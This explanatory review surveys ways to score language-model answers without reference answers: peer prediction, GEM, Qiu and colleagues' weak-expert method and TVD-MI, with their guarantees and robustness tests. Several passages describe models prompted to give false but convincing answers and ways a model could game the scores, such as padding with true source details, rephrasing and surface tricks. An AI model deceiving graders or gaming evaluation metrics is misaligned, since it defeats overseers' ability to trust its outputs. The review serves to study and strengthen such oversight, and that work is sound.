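The same accounting can apply to the replies in a conversation instead of the steps of an answer. Gorle, Yadav and Weissman (2025), in *Quantifying Information Gain and Redundancy in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, propose two measures. Information gain per turn is the new information, in bits, that a model's reply adds. The token waste ratio is the share of a reply's tokens (words and word fragments) that are redundant given the conversation so far. If 60 tokens of a 100-token reply only repeat earlier turns, the ratio is 0.6.

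Gorle and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The gain per turn fell when nobody introduced new information, and waste rose when the models always chose the most likely next word. When a conversation switched to an unrelated question, the gain was no lower than when the same question started a new conversation, so a long history doesn't by itself reduce the gain.

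Both definitions refer only to the reply and the conversation before it, so neither requires a known correct answer. They also don't measure the gain from a reasoning step, because a reply can add new information without bringing anyone closer to an answer. A false claim counts as new information the first time it appears, and a repeated claim counts as waste even if it is true.

*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) also uses no judge. It represents each turn as a list of numbers and gives less credit to a turn that resembles earlier ones. In one test, a model tried to guess a film by asking yes-or-no questions, some of which were redundant from the fifth turn on. In a similar test, the information gain recovered once the model returned to new questions.

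*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) measures efficiency by the number of tokens a model uses for each correct fact, which requires knowing which facts are correct. Twelve of 13 models used more tokens per correct fact in a conversation than when answering a single question. For ten of the models, the longer conversational replies also contained significantly fewer contradicted facts per token.

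## Using peer answers and token probabilities

A reasoning step gets credit for raising the log probability of a final answer. A grader can score a whole answer the same way, by measuring how much reading it raises the log probability of a peer answer, which is another answer to the same task. This method requires a peer answer, but the grader doesn't need to know which answer is right.

### Peer prediction

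Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced this idea, called peer prediction, in 2005. They wanted to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check, such as whether they enjoyed a meal. Under their rule, the payer uses one person's report to predict another's and pays the first person according to how good the prediction was:

score of person i = log p(report of person j | report of person i).

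Suppose 75% of a restaurant's diners enjoy their meal. The chance that another diner liked the food is 80% if the first diner liked it and 60% if the first diner disliked it. If the payer rewarded matching reports, a diner who disliked the food would do better to lie, because "good" would match 60% of the time and "bad" only 40%. Under the log rule, with logarithms to base 2, an honest "bad" scores −0.97 on average and a false "good" scores −1.12. The lie scores lower because it makes the payer too confident that the other diner will say "good".

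This rule has two weaknesses. The payer has to know the percentages in advance, and the diners can score higher by all saying "good" regardless of what they ate. Each of them then scores −0.32, compared with an average of −0.78 when everyone is honest.

In 2004, Drazen Prelec had published a scheme that doesn't need known percentages. His Bayesian Truth Serum asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, showed that both schemes are cases of a more general principle of paying people for the mutual information between their reports. Diners who always say "good" would then earn nothing, because a report that never varies carries no information. But Kong and Schoenebeck also proved that, in some settings, a truthful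 scheme that works without known percentages can't pay honest people strictly more than people who all swap their labels. The two observers who call every even roll of the die "odd" would earn as much as honest ones.

### From short reports to whole texts

A payer can estimate how often one reviewer answers "good" when another does, but not how often one page-long review accompanies another, because almost every review is unique. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gets the probability from a language model. Its Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) puts one review in the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to the other. A variant, GSPPM, also puts a synopsis in the prompt, such as the abstract of the paper under review. On reviews from ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference, both versions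 scored human reviews highest on average, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's.

GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, adapts GPPM for comparing language models. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, base it on pointwise mutual information, which is the quantity inside the average in the formula for mutual information. For a candidate answer x and a peer answer y,

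PMI(x; y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ] = log p(y | x) − log p(y).

The two forms are equal because p(x, y) = p(x)·p(y | x). The second is more practical, because a language model can estimate both of its terms. Applied to reviews of research papers, the method works like this:

1. A language model rewrites both reviews in a common style, with one judgement per line. Each line starts with a phrase such as "The reviewer appreciates" or "The reviewer criticizes".
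2. Another language model calculates the probability of each token in the peer review, given the tokens before it. The sum of their logarithms is log p(y).
3. The same model repeats the calculation with the candidate review in its prompt, which gives log p(y | x).
4. The grader subtracts log p(y) from log p(y | x) and averages the result over many papers.

Suppose log p(y) is −150 and log p(y | x) is −120. The candidate then scores −120 − (−150) = 30 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The candidate made the peer review about ten trillion times more probable, but if the review has 100 tokens, the average token became only 35% more probable.

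GPPM does not subtract log p(y). This doesn't affect a reviewer's incentives, because nothing the reviewer writes can change log p(y). It does matter for a benchmark, because a log probability of −120 is a gain of 30 if log p(y) was −150, but no gain if it was already −120.

The rewriting step stops a candidate from earning credit for vocabulary or layout that happens to match the peer's. It also removes information, because its instructions require the model to leave out specifics such as methods, findings and mathematical symbols. After rewriting, a review that identifies a wrong equation might look much like one that complains vaguely about the mathematics.

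Two reviews of the same paper also resemble each other simply because they share a topic. GEM-S deals with this by giving the model a synopsis s in both calculations:

GEM-S = log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | s).

Suppose the abstract alone raises the log probability of the peer review from −150 to −135. A candidate review that only paraphrases the abstract might also raise it to −135, which would score 15 nats under GEM. It would score zero under GEM-S, because the model already had the abstract. If a more thoughtful review and the abstract together raised the log probability to −118, that review would score 17 nats under GEM-S.

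Both versions need a peer answer for every task, but it doesn't have to be correct. An ordinary review by another reader will do, although Xu and colleagues call these texts "reference responses", which can suggest an answer key. Both versions also need access to a model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Lu and colleagues describe a workaround in which a model splits the peer review into separate judgements and rates how strongly the candidate supports or contradicts each one, on a scale from −3 to 3. Robertson and Koyejo avoid token probabilities by asking a critic whether two answers share a source.

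### What the mathematics guarantees

Suppose one reviewer's reports contain only what you could produce by deleting or scrambling parts of another's. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough papers, GEM won't score the worse reviewer more than ε higher than the better one, where ε bounds the error in the language model's probabilities. If those probabilities are perfect, the worse reviewer can't score higher at all. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that implies such alterations can't add shared information.

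The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It must stay below ε for every review the better reviewer might write, which Xu and colleagues call a strong assumption. A large ε also weakens the guarantee. If ε were 40 nats, the guarantee would not help compare reviewers whose true scores differed by 30 nats.

They also checked whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. In theory, p(x)·p(y | x) and p(y)·p(x | y) are equal. For 5,328 pairs of reviews, the two estimates were close but not equal, with a rank correlation of 0.943. Long reviews have low probabilities in either calculation, so length could account for much of that agreement.

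The guarantee also doesn't apply when each reviewer notices something the other misses, which must be the usual case. Experiments therefore have to show whether the scores are any good.

### Tests on student and conference reviews

Xu and colleagues first tested GEM on about 180 reviews that students in a graduate machine-learning class had written of one another's project proposals. An instructor had graded each review A, B or C. GEM scored each review against the other reviews of the same proposal. One method they compared it with was an "examiner", in which GPT-4o graded each review against written criteria, a form of holistic grading.

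| Method | Rank correlation with the instructor's grades |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o examiner | 0.537 |
| GEM-S | 0.479 |
| GEM | 0.431 |
| GEM without rewriting | 0.300 |
| BLEU | 0.023 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.244 |

The examiner agreed most closely with the instructor and didn't need peer reviews. Its lead over GEM-S could be due to chance because there were so few reviews, but these results give no reason to prefer GEM-S for accuracy.

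The evidence for GEM comes from a different experiment, on 300 ICLR 2023 papers with three human reviews each. One review served as the candidate and the other two as peers. The researchers altered or replaced the candidate, then measured how far the average score moved, in standard deviations. Deleting sentences or substituting a review written from the abstract alone should lower the score, while rephrasing and padding should not raise it.

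| Change to the candidate review | GPT-4o examiner | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Deleted sentences filled in by GPT-4o | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replaced by a review of the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrased by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrased by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Padded with meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

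The examiner was much better at detecting missing sentences, but it gave higher scores for padding. It also scored reviews by a model that had read only the abstract above reviews by people who had presumably read the paper. GEM and GEM-S scores moved in the right direction every time. GEM-S penalised the abstract-only reviews about three times as heavily as GEM did, as expected from its formula.

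This resistance depends on the model that does the rewriting, which was GPT-4o in these tests. When Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 90B instead, GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades dropped to 0.274, and its scores rose after padding (+0.14) and after rephrasing by Llama 3.1 (+0.12). So the resistance to padding seems to come largely from a rewriting model good enough to remove it, rather than from the information measure.

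When GPT-4o rephrased restaurant reviews from Yelp, the examiner's scores rose by 0.30 to 0.45 standard deviations and GEM's barely changed. Replacing a review with one of a different restaurant lowered GEM's score by 0.52 and the examiner's by only 0.20. The examiner had no other review of the restaurant for comparison, so a well-written review of the wrong place could still look good. *Implementability of Information Elicitation Mechanisms with Pre-Trained Language Models* (Robertson, Cha and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier estimator of mutual information on ICLR 2023 reviews. The estimator also scored the original reviews above manipulated versions.

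### GRE-bench and its human baseline

GRE-bench applies GEM to language models' reviews of the same 300 papers, with human reviews as the peer answers. New papers and reviews appear every year, so the questions can be replaced before models see them in training.

GEM can score one person's review against another's, which gives a human baseline. Several large models scored above this baseline under GEM and under GEM-S with the abstract as the synopsis. Xu and colleagues suspected that the models were repeating strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated themselves, which busy human reviewers often leave out. When they added a summary of those points to the synopsis, the human reviewers came first. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, fell from 25.8 under GEM to 11.5 with the abstract and 5.9 with the longer synopsis, so most of its GEM score came from information already in the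 paper. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people still write more informative reviews than current models.

The choice of synopsis determines what counts as information, and here it determined whether people or machines scored higher. The scores also depend on which model supplies the probabilities. Claude 3 Opus got its GEM score of 25.8 with Llama 3.1 70B, but 60.9 with the 8B version. The two versions produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.93, so the scores are useful for comparing models. They are not absolute amounts of information, because the true mutual information between two sets of reviews can't depend on the model used to measure it.

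### Weak models scoring stronger ones

GEM's tests concern reviews, which are partly matters of opinion. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics to law. Most of these questions have known answers, which the researchers used only to check the results. The models that answer the questions are "participants", and the models that supply the probabilities are "experts", although an expert can be far weaker than a participant. The score of participant s is

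Σ [ log pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log pⱼ(Aₜ) ],

where the sum runs over participants t and experts j, and A stands for an answer. Each term is the same subtraction as in GEM. There is no rewriting step. Instead, the expert first reads three earlier questions with the answers that both participants gave, so it can learn how they tend to answer.

A participant answers honestly when it reports what it believes, even if that belief is wrong. If all participants share the same beliefs about how the answers relate, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to change. No other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result for participants whose beliefs differ, if there are enough varied participants and experts.

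With Mistral 7B as the expert, larger Llama 3.1 models tended to score higher than smaller ones, up to the version with 405 billion parameters. To test resistance to deception, the researchers ran several copies of one model and told some to give false but convincing answers. With SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters, as the expert, the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than the deceptive copy on 78.5% of questions. An ordinary judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

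Resistance to deception generally improved as the gap in size grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the target's answer on its own, so the other participant's answer adds little, while a weak expert has to rely on that answer and so gains more if it is honest and loses more if it is misleading. There were exceptions to the pattern, as Qwen2.5-3B favoured the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B on only 44.3% of questions, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured the honest copy of the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B on 80.6%.

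The researchers also used the scores for training. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores to answers with low ones. The expert, a 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM, was about one-sixtieth of Llama's size. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. However, only one of the four participants that supplied the answers had instructions to deceive, so most of the answers were honest.

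Catching ordinary mistakes is harder than catching deliberate lies. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well scores matched the correctness of individual answers, using participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Correlation with correctness: peer prediction | Correlation with correctness: ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
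| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because correctness is binary and the scores are not. It is more worrying that, with a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. Peer prediction looks useful when the only available grader is much weaker than the models it grades, but asking a judge directly worked better here when the judge was comparable to those models.

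Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. The method therefore still needs some reference answers to set it up, and the best expert on those questions may not be the best on others. The correlation between average score and average accuracy varied widely by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

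### Agreement is not truth

None of these scores involves checking an answer against the facts, so a mistake that the peer shares earns credit. Suppose a peer answer also says that Marie Curie won the 1911 prize for discovering uranium. A model might give the word "uranium" in the peer answer a probability of 0.8 after reading the flawed Curie answer, but 0.05 after reading a correct answer that names polonium. The flawed answer would earn about 2.8 nats more because it shares the peer's error.

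More peers help only if they don't all make that error. In one experiment by Qiu and colleagues with four participants and Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored above them. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still generally scored higher when half of the participants were deceptive.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the method does more than reward similarity to the majority. They repeated their deception tests with participants from different model families, half of them deceptive, and again found that weaker experts resisted deception better. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't address a false belief that all the models learned from the same sources, because every model would report it honestly.

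Peer prediction protects minority views only on average, as the diner with the bad meal shows. Honest reports score higher over many meals, but an honest "bad" scores log₂(0.6/0.75), or −0.32 bits, whenever the other diner says "good". GEM has the same problem with single answers. If one reviewer finds a fatal error in a proof and the others miss it, pointing out the error doesn't help predict their reviews and may make them less probable. It could lower the reviewer's score even if it is the most valuable point in any of the reviews. GEM is therefore safer for comparing reviewers over hundreds of papers than for judging one review.

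Prelec's approach can sometimes find the right answer when only a minority gives it. Lu and colleagues mention the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this can usually guess that others will get it wrong. Suppose 35% of people answer "no", but the crowd predicted on average that only 25% would. Under the rule Prelec and colleagues proposed in 2017, the grader should choose "no" because it is more popular than predicted. This requires asking everyone for a prediction as well as an answer, which GEM doesn't do, and it works only if some people know the right answer.

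Peer answers that all come from one model are a more practical danger. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted reviews written by GPT-4o, GEM might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score. Their proof assumes that the candidate and peer answers are related only through the task, but two answers from the same model also share that model's habits. GEM therefore needs peer answers that contain some original human information. When human answers aren't available, using answers from several developers' models might reduce the problem, since Tan and colleagues found that models often differ in the errors they consistently make.

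The same thing happens when hired data labellers copy their labels from a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) calls the copied labels "cheap signals", because they take little effort and can agree with one another more than careful human judgements do. The paper's remedy resembles GEM-S. The project's organiser also gets labels from a language model and measures how much workers agree beyond what those labels explain. Among questions to which the model gave the same label, a worker gains points for agreeing with a colleague on the same question and loses points if their answers to two different questions agree. Someone who only copies the model should score near zero.

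This works only to the extent that the project's model resembles the one the workers used. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models on two sets of subjective labelling tasks. When the project and the workers used the same model, human labels still agreed with each other more than model labels did after this adjustment, so the method could catch people who copied or guessed some of their answers. But the adjustment usually left some agreement among the model labels. A worker could exploit this by combining an honest opinion with the chatbot's answer, for example by answering "yes" whenever either is yes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching workers who cheat in such ways may require checking a substantial number of answers against known labels.

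## Testing whether two answers share a source

Robertson and Koyejo propose TVD-MI, a measure whose critic only has to determine whether two whole answers respond to the same source, such as the same news article or research paper. The critic isn't given the source and doesn't rank the answers. Unlike GEM, TVD-MI doesn't need token probabilities.

### From decisions to a score

The grader makes two kinds of pairs. A real pair contains two answers to the same task, and a shuffled pair contains answers to two different tasks. The critic judges many pairs of both kinds without knowing which is which, and the grader calculates

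score = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

The true positive rate is the share of real pairs that the critic labels as real, and the true negative rate is the share of shuffled pairs that it labels as shuffled. If it labels 84 of 100 real pairs and 88 of 100 shuffled pairs correctly, the score is 0.84 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.72. Subtracting 1 gives a score of zero to a critic that labels every pair the same way, since it is right about all the pairs of one kind and wrong about all the others. W. J. Youden proposed this formula in 1950 for rating medical tests.

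The score estimates a form of mutual information based on total variation distance. Shannon's version averages the logarithms of probability ratios, while this one adds up the differences between the same probabilities:

I(X;Y) = ½ Σ |p(x,y) − p(x)·p(y)|.

When the two people watch the same die and report "even" or "odd", each of the two matching pairs of reports has probability 1/2 and each of the two mismatched pairs has probability 0. If the reports were independent, each of the four pairs would have probability 1/4. The four absolute differences add up to 1, and half of that is 0.5. The best critic labels a pair "same die" whenever the reports match, which is correct for all of the real pairs and half of the shuffled ones, so it also scores 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5.

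On average, no critic's score can exceed the true value, so a low score can mean either that the answers share little or that the critic failed to detect what they share.

The formula assumes a yes-or-no decision, but the prompt that Robertson and Koyejo used for peer reviews has three labels: "significant gain", "little gain" and "no gain". Someone has to decide how to count "little gain", and counting it as "same source" would raise the true positive rate and lower the true negative rate. In the prompt, Robertson and Koyejo instruct the critic to look for shared details, similar topics and overlaps that would be unlikely if the sources were different. The critic can reason in writing before it picks a label, which is the "step-by-step" in the paper's title, but only the label affects the score.

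The choice of shuffled pairs also affects how much detail the critic needs. If the other tasks are about Hawaii and house prices, the critic can match two answers about Marie Curie by her name alone, so "Marie Curie was a scientist" would score as well as a full answer. The critic needs more details to match them when the other tasks are about Pierre Curie and Irène Joliot-Curie.

### Why rewriting an answer can't add information

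Suppose a model rewrites its answers in the hope of a better score. The data processing inequality, the theorem behind GEM's guarantee, implies that this can't raise the true mutual information. For TVD-MI, the proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose the best possible critic for the rewritten answers scores 0.6.
2. Build a second critic for the original answers. It rewrites each original in the same way and then consults the first critic.
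3. The second critic ends up judging the same pairs as the first, so it also scores 0.6.
4. The best possible critic for the originals does at least as well as the second critic, so it scores at least 0.6.
5. The true value is the best critic's score, so the originals share at least as much information with the peer answers as the rewritten versions do.

In the die example, if both observers report the number they see, the true value is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. If one of them reports only "even" or "odd", the true value drops to 0.5, and rewording "even" cannot recover the number rolled.

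If a model can only rewrite what it knows, honest reporting is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the peer does. It isn't always better, because a rewrite that loses no information, such as swapping "even" and "odd", gets the same score.

The proof requires that the rewriting use nothing except the answer itself. Step 2 fails without this condition, so the proof doesn't cover a model that goes back to the source for more material. Suppose other answers about Curie are likely to mention Warsaw, Pierre and the Sorbonne, so a model adds all three. Its answer now shares more with the others, and the true mutual information can rise, although none of those details explains why she won two prizes. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that an answer could gain by adding as much detail from the source as possible, but they didn't test this. The gap is serious because a model can easily learn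 to pad an answer with true details.

The proof also assumes the best possible critic. A real critic makes mistakes, which weaken the guarantee as they do for GEM. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the critic's average score is always within ε of the true value, even on text designed to fool it, rewriting can raise the score by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.1, rewriting could raise the score by up to 0.2, which could easily exceed the difference between two models.

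### What a limited sample can certify

Robertson and Koyejo chose total variation over Shannon information partly because of a theorem about small samples. Suppose a statistician wants to guarantee that the mutual information is at least some value, using N pairs and no assumptions about how the answers are distributed. With probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, the value that the statistician can guarantee is no higher than

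- 1 − 1/(2kN²) for total variation, and
- log(2kN²) for Shannon information.

δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is wrong, and k is any whole number. A larger k makes the limit hold more often but loosens it. With N = 100 and k = 10, 2kN² is 200,000, so the ceilings are 0.999995 and 12.2 nats. If δ is 5%, the limit holds at least 85% of the time.

These ceilings equal the true values for two people who watch the same fair die with 200,000 faces. A hundred rolls would probably all be different, whether the die had 200,000 faces or a billion. If the statistician only counts how often each result occurs, the two dice look the same, so any guarantee has to hold for the smaller die.

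This barely affects total variation, because 0.999995 is already close to the maximum of 1. Shannon information has no maximum, and for the billion-faced die it would be 20.7 nats, well above the ceiling. Raising the ceiling to 30 nats would take about 730,000 pairs.

An estimator may not come close to the upper limit on what anyone can certify. In the example with 84 and 88 correct decisions, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 0.62 to 0.82. The theorem also covers only methods that count how often pairs recur, whereas a critic reads the text. The theorem is a reason to prefer total variation in the worst case, but it doesn't show that any particular critic is accurate or hard to fool.

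### The ten-domain study

Robertson and Koyejo tested TVD-MI in a pre-registered study, publishing their plan before running it. The study covers ten datasets: two of German–English translation, seven of summarisation and one of peer review. They later departed from the plan by expanding from three datasets to ten, merging four categories of answer into two, and adding one of the two main tests.

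For each task, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote answers under about 30 sets of instructions. The "good faith" instructions asked for a faithful answer or one in an unusual style such as poetry. The "problematic" instructions asked for distortion or minimal effort. For example, one set told the model to change numbers and places in a news story while keeping it plausible, and another allowed only three bullet points of up to five words each.

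Some of these categories are debatable. A humorous translation counted as good faith and a sarcastic one as low effort, and a review that glossed over a paper's limitations counted as good faith. The results measure how well each method separated the researchers' categories, which may differ from how well it matched readers' opinions.

GPT-4o-mini was also the critic and the judge. As the judge, it picked the better of two answers, with or without the source text. The first test measured effect size, the difference between the average scores of good-faith and problematic answers, divided by a standard deviation. The second measured AUC, which here is roughly how often a pair of faithful answers outscored a pair with one faithful and one problematic answer (guessing gives 0.5).

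| Domain | Effect size: TVD-MI | Effect size: judge with source | Effect size: judge without source | AUC: TVD-MI | AUC: judge with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News translation | 3.32 | 2.53 | 0.24 | 0.710 | 0.654 |
| Book translation | 3.08 | 3.50 | −0.62 | 0.703 | 0.743 |
| Chat summaries (SAMSum) | 6.14 | 2.70 | 0.54 | 0.754 | 0.655 |
| Medical summaries (PubMed) | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 | 0.753 | 0.717 |
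| Summaries of several news articles (Multi-News) | 6.55 | 4.06 | 0.54 | 0.755 | 0.726 |
| Summaries of US bills (BillSum) | 5.91 | 4.23 | 0.16 | 0.732 | 0.675 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 5.87 | 3.55 | 0.72 | 0.762 | 0.686 |
| Reddit stories (Reddit TIFU) | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.05 | 0.772 | 0.655 |
| Very short news summaries (XSum) | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 | 0.767 | 0.645 |
| Peer reviews (ICLR 2023) | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 | 0.544 | 0.483 |

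The researchers had set an effect size of 0.5 as the threshold for success. TVD-MI met it in all ten domains, the judge with the source in nine, and the judge without it in four. In three domains, the judge without the source preferred the problematic answers on average. That judge and the critic were the same model, and neither saw the source, so asking about shared information worked better than asking about quality under those conditions.

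On the Reddit stories, TVD-MI had a huge effect size, but its AUC of 0.772 means that it scored a faithful pair below a mixed pair roughly a quarter of the time. Effect size compares averages over many pairs, while AUC compares individual pairs. TVD-MI therefore seems much better at comparing ways of answering over many tasks than at picking out one bad answer.

TVD-MI did best at moderate compression, with a fitted peak at about 11 to 1. The researchers had predicted that detection would weaken steadily as the answer became shorter relative to its source. They suggest the peak arises because translations of the same sentence are too similar to tell apart, while reviews of the same paper vary too much. But translation had the least compression and peer review the most, so the type of task could explain the pattern equally well.

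### Where TVD-MI did worse

The judge with the source had a larger effect size than TVD-MI on book translations and medical summaries, and a higher AUC on the translations. Robertson and Koyejo repeated part of the study on those two domains with Llama 3.3 70B as both critic and judge. The judge with the source again had the larger effect size, 4.74 against TVD-MI's 1.85 on 30 book passages and 9.68 against 6.71 on 100 medical papers. A simple comparison of numerical representations of the texts also scored higher than TVD-MI on the book passages, at 2.23, though with so few passages that difference could easily be chance. The repetition doesn't show whether TVD-MI's lead in the other eight domains would hold with a different model.

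In peer review, TVD-MI's AUC was 0.544, barely better than guessing, though none of the other methods did better. This weak result matters because peer review is the only one of the three tasks that normally has no reference answer.

The average scores of single strategies show what the critic misses.

| Strategy | TVD-MI | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **News summaries** | | | |
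| Human reference | 0.636 | 0.234 | 0.117 |
| Faithful | 0.702 | 0.876 | 0.832 |
| Facts changed | 0.371 | 0.324 | 0.672 |
| Hints of a conspiracy added | 0.623 | 0.703 | 0.777 |
| Low effort | 0.386 | 0.355 | 0.370 |
| **Peer reviews** | | | |
| Human reviewer | 0.818 | 0.436 | 0.383 |
| Faithful | 0.901 | 0.698 | 0.909 |
| Results altered | 0.893 | 0.565 | 0.750 |
| Method misrepresented | 0.758 | 0.615 | 0.913 |
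| Low effort | 0.894 | 0.539 | 0.777 |

The conspiracy summaries hinted at hidden agendas that weren't in the article, yet they scored almost as high as the human summaries. Changing the facts lowered the score much more, which makes sense because changed facts no longer match the peer answers, while an invention added to a correct summary leaves the matching facts in place. TVD-MI can therefore miss a fabrication that comes with enough true detail. The judges did worse on this comparison, scoring the conspiracy summaries far above the human ones.

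Under TVD-MI, low-effort peer reviews and those with altered results scored within 0.01 of the faithful ones, and above the human reviews. The judge that was given the source separated the faithful reviews more clearly from the low-effort and altered ones, but it rated the human reviews lowest of all.

### Changes to the surface of the text

Robertson and Koyejo also altered the appearance of the Reddit summaries by switching letters between upper and lower case, changing the formatting, adding a run of X's, or inserting short codes at regular intervals. TVD-MI's AUC fell from 0.772 to between 0.707 and 0.759. The AUC of the judge given the source went from 0.655 to between 0.536 and 0.667, and that of the judge without it stayed close to 0.5.

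TVD-MI looks less robust than GPPM when judged by effect size. Its effect size fell by 1.48 on average, or about a fifth, while GPPM's fell by 0.19, or about a twentieth. TVD-MI still separated the two groups more widely after the changes. The researchers expected total variation to hold up better than measures based on log probabilities. The evidence for this theory is mixed, because GPPM is such a measure and lost less than TVD-MI, but an estimate of Shannon mutual information lost about four-fifths of its effect size, as they expected.

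All four changes raised TVD-MI's average score, by 0.03 to 0.11, although none added anything about the stories. The critic may have mistaken the inserted patterns for shared content. The changes were fixed in advance, so a model that could try many versions and keep the best might gain more.

### Ranking models with fewer scores

Thirty strategies make 870 comparisons per task if the critic reads each pair in both orders. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, reduces the work by treating the scores like exam results. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, explains each result by the ability of the examinee and the difficulty of the question. In Robertson's version,

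sᵢⱼ ≈ θᵢ − bⱼ,

where sᵢⱼ is the average TVD-MI score of strategy i against the other strategies on task j, θᵢ is the strategy's ability and bⱼ is the task's difficulty. If strategy A scores 0.5 on one task and 0.3 on another, the second task is harder by 0.2. If strategy B scores 0.4 on the first task, it should score about 0.2 on the second, so nobody needs to measure that score.

Real scores fit this pattern only roughly. On medical summaries, the typical departure was 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1, and one in twenty was larger than 0.47. These departures mostly averaged out. The ranking of the 30 strategies from a third of the scores correlated with the ranking from the fuller data at 0.97 for medical summaries, 0.98 for book translation and 0.95 for peer review. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the critic on 100 of the medical papers, the two models' rankings correlated at 0.87.

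Item response models usually apply a curved transformation to scores first. Robertson argues that TVD-MI scores fit the additive pattern better without one, but leaving it out made almost no difference to predictions. The average error on unseen scores was 0.121 without a transformation and 0.122 or 0.123 with the two usual ones.

Computing only a random third of the scores also saves less than two-thirds of the work, because each score is an average of comparisons with the other strategies. If one comparison counts towards both strategies' scores, a third of the scores still needs about 56% of the comparisons, unless each score also uses fewer of them.

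A ranking that is recovered efficiently can still be poor. When Robertson averaged each strategy's scores over all the tasks, the averages separated faithful from problematic strategies with an AUC of 0.967 on medical summaries but only 0.646 on peer reviews. More comparisons of the same kind would probably not improve the peer-review result, because the critic gave careless and careful reviews nearly the same scores.

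### A test by another team

*We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs*, a post on Robertson's website, applies TVD-MI to more models, but it isn't an independent test. Xu and colleagues tested TVD-MI independently, although their team includes designers of the rival methods GEM and GPPM. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as the critic on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions.

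They changed the texts in two ways. Some changes removed or corrupted information, for example by deleting every other sentence, and a method failed the test if its average score didn't clearly drop. Other changes were meant to raise the score without adding information, for example by rephrasing or by exaggerating every opinion, and a method failed if its score clearly rose.

| Method | Failed to penalise lost information (37 tests) | Rewarded manipulation (30 tests) | Correlation with human ratings on four datasets |
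|---|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 15 | 0 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| TVD-MI by claims | 3 | 0 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| GEM | 5 | 7 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 5 | 20 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4 | 18 | 0.30 to 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 5 | 19 | 0.26 to 0.63 |

TVD-MI's perfect record against manipulation is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because its score barely responds to anything and so would seldom rise anyway. Each answer's score came from only five decisions by the critic, one about a matching answer and four about unrelated ones. If the critic gets all five right, the answer receives the maximum score, regardless of its quality.

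Results on ICLR 2026 reviews suggest that the critic was mostly recognising the topic. Replacing a review with one of a different paper lowered TVD-MI's average score by almost nine standard deviations. Reversing the reviewer's verdict changed the score by −0.05, writing the review from the abstract alone changed it by −0.12, and cutting the review to about a tenth of its length changed it by +0.01. All three small changes could be due to chance.

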